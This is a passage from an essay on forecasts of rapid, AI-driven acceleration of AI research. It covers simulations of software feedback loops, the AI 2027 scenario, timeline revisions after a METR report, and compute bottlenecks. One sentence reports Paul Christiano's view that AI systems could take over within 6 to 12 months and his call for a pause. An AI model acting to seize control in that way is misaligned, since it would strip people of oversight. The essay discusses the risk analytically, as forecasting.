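| Doublings of pace from one doubling of AI labour, *p* | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

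Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, where a doubling is any improvement as useful as having twice as many AI researchers. With a speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes about 11 days. After each doubling, the simulation multiplies the doubling time by 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) and lowers *r* by a fixed amount, chosen so that *r* reaches zero when software can improve no further.

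At the median values, progress accelerates fairly gently after the initial jump, with the second doubling taking about 3 percent less time than the first. Once software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limit, *r* falls below 1 and progress slows.

Repeating the simulation with new draws gives a 57 percent chance that at least three years of AI progress fit into one year, and an 18 percent chance that at least ten years do. The chances of fitting the same progress into four months are 41 percent for three years and 12 percent for ten. Davidson and Houlden trust these results to one significant figure at most.

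The initial speed-up has the most influence on the one-year results. Software supplied half of past progress in the model, so three years of overall progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before, and ten years of progress requires it to improve 20 times as fast. If software kept its initial speed all year, 60 percent of the sampled speed-ups would be high enough for three years of progress and 17 percent would be high enough for ten. The simulation's figures are almost the same, because the feedback loop speeds up progress in some runs and slows it in others.

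The loop matters more for sudden change. Making three years of progress in four months requires software to improve 18 times as fast as before. Only 21 percent of the initial speed-ups are that high, about half the simulation's figure of 41 percent.

Davidson and Houlden based the speed-up largely on researchers' guesses. Five researchers' answers implied a tenfold speed-up of software when they were asked about the total, and a 28-fold speed-up when they were asked about each source of improvement separately. A formula with equal weights for thinking and experimental compute gives a 15-fold speed-up if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1, about 7.5-fold if σ is 0.83, and twofold if σ is 0.5. The median they chose, 8, therefore already allows for a mild compute bottleneck, but a severe one would put almost every run near the bottom of the range.

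Their value for *r* also depends on judgement. They start from the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, double it because better training makes AI researchers more capable as well as cheaper, and raise it to 4 to include post-training. They then lower it to 3 because the number of experiments stops growing, to 1.7 because researchers can no longer exploit larger and larger hardware, and to 1.2 because the easy improvements will be gone. Without the two increases, the same proportional reductions would leave *r* at about 0.4. Ho and Whitfill's range after correcting for scarce compute includes that value, so much of the disagreement is over how much more useful AI researchers become as they get more capable.

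A variant in which the company must retrain its models gives nearly the same results. In another, AI speeds up research gradually before full automation, and the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32 percent. But this variant also starts further from the limits of software and with a higher *r*.

### Experiments and research taste in AI 2027

The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The team later added a note that 2027 was their most likely single year, but that their medians were later. At publication, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion was 2028, and others on the team expected it later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s, according to *Introducing AI 2027* on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. Davidson and Houlden's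 simulation gives roughly a 20 percent chance of an explosion faster than the one in *AI 2027*.

The scenario's main answer to scarce compute is that smarter researchers use it more efficiently, according to a passage from Alexander's blog preserved on the wiki page *ai 2027*. If compute stays constant and algorithms improve ten times as fast, overall progress is still five times as fast, because algorithms account for about half of it.

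The *AI 2027* team also asked AI researchers how much their progress would slow if they had a tenth of their compute, and the answers averaged 40 percent. If every further tenfold cut had the same effect, researchers with a thousandth of their compute would still progress at 22 percent of their normal speed. That extrapolation goes far beyond the question the researchers answered, and the smallest useful experiment may need more compute than they would have left.

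Research taste makes the biggest difference in the team's estimates. They expected an AI system that matches the best human programmers to speed up research about fivefold, and one that also surpasses the best researchers to speed it up 417-fold. Most of that gain has to come from choosing experiments better and learning more from each one, because the shortage of experiments limits how much faster coding alone can help.

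The same team, now called the AI Futures Project, builds this idea into its forecasting model, where coding labour and experimental compute determine how many experiments a company can run, and research taste determines how much progress each one brings. A shortage of chips limits what additional AI programmers can achieve. But if taste becomes ten times better, the same number of experiments brings ten times the progress, even when chips are scarce. The model's prediction of an explosion therefore depends heavily on how far taste can improve beyond that of the best humans, which nobody has observed.

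### Different milestones and different dates

Forecasts that seem to disagree may be about different events.

| Milestone | Definition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | A company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Kokotajlo, April 2026: median of mid-2028 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI | AI Futures Project, November 2026: probably 2027 |
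| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | AI Futures Project, November 2026: 35–65% before 2028 |
| Artificial general intelligence | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026: median of 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

AI could automate AI research years before it can do every other office job, particularly if other jobs require data that AI companies do not have. Someone can therefore forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and still expect general intelligence much later. The AI Futures Project expects a short gap because it thinks the automated researchers will build the more general system.

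Definitions do not explain the whole disagreement. The AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds that AI will surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028, although that is at least as hard as outperforming a 90th-percentile professional. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also expects general intelligence later than its median of 2050 suggests. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute reported a median probability of 80 percent that general intelligence arrives before 2100. Half of that probability falls before 2050, which implies about a 40 percent chance by then. The panel's superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting world events, gave a slightly earlier median of 2047.

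Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, give more specific reasons for expecting slow change. In an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, they argued that AI able to replace remote workers was still decades away, with Erdil's median estimate at about 2045. They attributed most past advances to enormous increases in compute and thought only a few more such increases were possible before money and energy ran short. Davidson and Houlden report that Erdil had also argued, with Matthew Barnett, that a software-only explosion would end within one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. On this view, compute is scarce and hard to replace, whereas the AI Futures Project expects research taste to produce much more progress from the same compute.

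Recent experience counts against the slower forecasts, at least over short periods. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. But forecasters who were wrong about the next year's test scores could still be right that experiments or data will become scarce later. Outside inputs also kept growing during those 18 months, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when that growth stops.

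### Forecasts after METR's report

The AI Futures Project had already changed its views more than once. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in February that quantitative measures of progress had advanced at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Leaving aside any help from AI, they expected further delay because training compute and research staff would grow more slowly. Much of the 65 percent figure came from benchmarks and data centre construction. According to a passage quoted on Second Thoughts, AI's boost to researchers had reached only 17 percent of the predicted level.

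By April, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. To estimate when coding would be automated, they now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. They had previously relied on METR's time horizon, but nobody knew what length of task would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite length would.

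METR's November report led to a much larger revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined METR's estimate of the acceleration with its guess that AI had caused about 80 percent of it. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI contributes 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the increase, so AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. That put AI's contribution five months ahead of the original scenario. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive on the team, had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November.

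Kokotajlo previously saw a 50 percent chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Eli Lifland's median was about 2030, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*. All the forecasters now expect one in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much.

They reached this conclusion by several routes:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
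|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the estimated speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The three simpler methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so they might be too cautious. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because all four methods rely heavily on recent data from one company. The earliest date also comes from a model that had given the observed speed-up a very low probability. Keeping only that model's fast runs doesn't change the assumptions that may have caused the error. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the model's date became later. They examined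 possible reasons for the error but reached no firm conclusion.

Cotra called the report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. On her reasoning, a bottleneck can make the evidence more striking, because the same speedup then implies a larger rise in researchers' productivity. Algorithms are only part of progress, so she estimates that they must have improved two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so if labour and compute matter equally and σ is 1, labour must have become four to nine times as productive. She raises this to about ten because the company has used up easy ideas faster. If acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

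Paul Christiano, another prominent AI safety researcher, now predicts very rapid progress. According to *Quickly, There's No Time*, he told Patel that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and he called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz changed his view less. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50 percent, and thinks people shocked by METR's findings should have believed the companies' statements months earlier. He also warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

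Naam did not join the revision. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that extrapolations from benchmarks greatly overestimate the tasks AI can complete in real work. Between June and October, the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete inside the company with 80 percent success grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. He also includes data from Google, but has little from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures.

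Like his earlier figures from OpenAI, these are stronger evidence against forecasts of fully automated research in 2027 than against METR's estimate of the present speed. The AI Futures Project has to assume that the remaining human contribution, especially taste, will disappear soon.

### How much a bottleneck rules out

AI progress could become dangerously fast despite a bottleneck, although critics of the intelligence explosion sometimes infer otherwise. Davidson and Houlden's simulation fixes the number of chips and limits how far software can improve, yet most runs still fit three years of progress into one. Three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT. Another such advance would start from systems that already match expert AI researchers, and governments and safety researchers would have a third of the usual time to respond.

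A stricter limit on research speed might not prevent this either. With ρ at −0.2 and two-thirds of the weight on compute, scarce experiments cap research at 7.6 times its present speed. A year of software improvement at that speed would bring 3.8 years of overall progress, though the total would be lower because new ideas get harder to find. But the cap would rule out ten years of progress in four months, which requires software to improve 60 times as fast as before. Whether a ceiling makes AI safe depends on whether progress reaches it before the systems become dangerous.

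Diminishing returns can also hide large practical gains. Hyperdimensional describes the pessimistic view that each tenfold increase in compute adds only another "nine" of reliability, taking a system from 90 to 99 and then 99.9 percent. On a 50-step task with that reliability at each step, where any error causes failure, the first tenfold increase would raise the success rate from 0.5 to 61 percent, and the second would raise it to 95 percent.

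The economic effects can be large for the same reason. Even with the severe bottleneck in Jones and Tonetti's calculation, AI could raise output by 18 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu are sceptical about timing, but in their 2023 review of the economics they found it plausible that AI able to broadly replace human labour would raise growth about tenfold. They thought high confidence in this was unjustified.

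### How much a year without bottlenecks shows

A mild bottleneck has little effect at first. Some readers of METR's report made the opposite inference, that acceleration will continue because METR found no clear bottleneck for the next twelve months, but a mild bottleneck could still slow it later. With ten times the labour, research speeds up almost as much at a σ of 0.83 as at a σ of 1, and Cotra's estimate of a two- to threefold acceleration is too rough to distinguish between them. With 900 times the labour, the figure Davidson and Houlden use for full automation, research becomes 10 times as fast at a σ of 0.83 and 30 times as fast at a σ of 1.

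The evidence counts against a very strict bottleneck. With a σ of 0.5 and equal weights, progress can at most double in speed, which is the low end of Cotra's range. Anyone who believes the limit is that low has to argue that METR overestimated the acceleration or AI's share of it, or that Anthropic's experimental compute also grew faster than before.

Other bottlenecks, such as the three months it takes to train a leading model, may hardly matter until research is much faster.
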